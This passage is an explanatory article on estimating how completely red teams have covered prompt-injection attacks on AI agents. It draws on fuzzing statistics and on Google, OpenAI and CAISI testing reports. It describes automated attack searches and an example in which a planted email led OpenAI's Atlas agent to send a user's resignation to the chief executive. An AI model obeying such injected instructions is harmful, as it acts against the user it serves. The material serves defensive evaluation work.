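In one test, a fuzzer ran on a library that reads image files. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred only once, so the estimated chance of a new path on the next input was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the estimate was 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer's own display was much less helpful because it showed only the time since the last new path, which could vary from a few seconds to 18 minutes. Böhme concluded that the user should probably stop after 24 hours. Six more days of fuzzing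 only raised the share of paths found from about 98% to 99.7%.

Red-teamers usually have far less data. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that the estimate is accurate for large samples, but *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which applies it to what language models know, describes its variance as extremely high. In the invented campaign, suppose 3 kinds appeared exactly twice. A standard approximation then gives a 95% interval from 0% to about 11%, so the team couldn't tell whether it had nearly finished or whether about one in every nine further successes would be of a new kind.

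Sorting mistakes add to the uncertainty, because a familiar attack with the wrong label can look like a kind seen only once. Böhme mentions a study in which experts judged whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee and were right only 60% of the time. Attack techniques may be no easier to sort. Damianakis and Psounis compared a model's labels with a person's and found that the two assigned exactly the same techniques to only 56% of templates.

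### Why one library gives a misleading answer

The estimate applies only to the source that produced the attacks. Suppose all 100 successes came from one library, and the team runs the same library again. The 5 kinds seen once will probably each succeed a second time, and the estimate will drop towards zero even though the team has tried nothing new. If the library contains no attacks on memory, the estimate can't reveal that gap. Böhme describes the same limit in fuzzing, where every statistical claim covers only the inputs the fuzzer can generate.

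Removing duplicates causes the opposite error. If the team keeps one example of each kind, every kind appears once and the estimate is 100%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) make this point about bug reports in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*. They use the estimate to predict how many users will meet a bug that testing missed, which works only if the data record how often people met each bug, rather than listing each bug once.

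Attackers who learn from their successes create another problem, because the successes aren't independent. A program that rewrites one good attack 50 times may produce 50 successes of one kind, making it look as if there is nothing new left to find. A team can reduce this problem by counting only one success from each separate search. The program may also suddenly start finding new kinds of attack. In Böhme's experiment, a related method predicted that the fuzzer would have run 71.7% of the software's code after 15 minutes, but the fuzzer adapted and reached 83.3%.

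Even an accurate estimate doesn't measure the risk from a real attacker. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas can treat beta testers as a sample of future users because both use the software in ordinary ways. But an attacker deliberately looks for rare weaknesses and needs only one. An unseen kind of attack could also be far more harmful than any the team has found.

The estimate is more useful when a team compares it across separate sources of attacks. Suppose the library's estimate is 5%, and the team brings in outside testers who haven't seen the library. If 6 of their first 20 successes are of new kinds, the library is nearly exhausted but the agent still has many undiscovered weaknesses. The team should also start a new count when the agent gets a new model or tool.

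### What laboratories and official bodies do

Google used both old and new attacks to test Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues took 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 and ran them on both models. The success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then ran new searches against Gemini 2.5, including the one that reached 94.6% with the calendar function, and concluded that the old attacks alone would have made the model look more robust than it was. The gap between 18% and 94.6% doesn't exactly measure the value of new attacks, because the 18% is an average over five tools, while the 94.6% is for the best text that a search found for one scenario after 2,160 queries.

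Shi and colleagues' results also give a reason to keep old attacks when a team has adaptive ones. They tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, using three search methods to develop attacks. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed against the undefended model did better than attacks developed against the defence itself. They suspect that some defences give the search poor feedback without making the model much safer. A team can check for this with little extra work by replaying attacks developed against the undefended model.

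Google also reuses its successful attacks to train later versions of Gemini. A model adapts them to other scenarios and writing styles, which produces many thousands of new training texts.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) puts more emphasis on new attacks. Atlas is a browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI trained a model to attack this agent. The model could try each idea in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise the attack. In one case, it planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

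When OpenAI's attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent on it and looks for improvements to its monitoring and other safeguards. OpenAI also puts known attacks through this process by imitating techniques it sees outside attackers use. It says its attacker found strategies missing from both its human red-teaming and external reports, but doesn't say how many. By July 2026, Wallace and colleagues reported that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests could measure little further progress.

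CAISI also combined old and new attacks in the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet described earlier. The three accounts give only partial figures for effort. Shi and colleagues count the queries each search needed and put the cost of a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 at less than $10. CAISI says its staff spent several days improving and extending AgentDojo.

None of these accounts reports what share of the work went to old attacks and what share to new ones, and none compares different splits of the same total effort. Damianakis and Psounis gave two strategies the same number of attempts, but one strategy refined a single attack while the other tried attacks from a catalogue, and neither included regression tests. The experiment Zorz describes compared two collections of different sizes.

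To compare splits directly, organisers could give several teams the same agent and budget, but assign each a different split between old and new attacks. Over a few updates to the agent, they would count the returning weaknesses and the new kinds of weakness that each team found. Until someone runs such a test, a team has to choose its split by judgement, and can adjust it as it learns how often its stored tests catch a regression and how often exploration finds something new.

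### What a report should state

Readers can't interpret an attack success rate unless they know how the team produced it. Chang and colleagues provide checklists for people who build benchmarks, defences and applications. Together with the problems described above, these suggest that a report on an agent should cover at least the following:

- **Origin of the attacks.** The report should give separate results for public libraries, the team's own past findings and newly written attacks. It should also say whether the developers had trained the model on any of them.
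- **Attempts.** Readers need the number of scenarios, the attempts at each one and the attempts spent on developing the attack beforehand.
- **Adaptation.** The report should say whether anyone revised the attacks after a failure, what the attacker could see and whether the attacker knew about the defences.
- **Coverage.** A list of techniques isn't enough. Chang and colleagues ask for the combinations of properties that occur in the same attack, and for agents the report should also show which data sources and actions the tests reached.
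- **Untested areas.** The team should list what it left out and why. An attack that the agent's design makes impossible is different from one that the team had no time to try.

Keeping the record of coverage doesn't have to cost much. Chang and colleagues had several models label attacks automatically, and the cheapest, GPT-5.6-Luna, cost about $0.0009 per case. But it made mistakes. In one case, the user wanted to pay a bill, and the attacker wanted a separate transfer that would reveal which music service the user subscribed to. The model labelled the attack as part of the user's task because both involved a payment. A person should therefore check a sample of the labels before the team relies on them.
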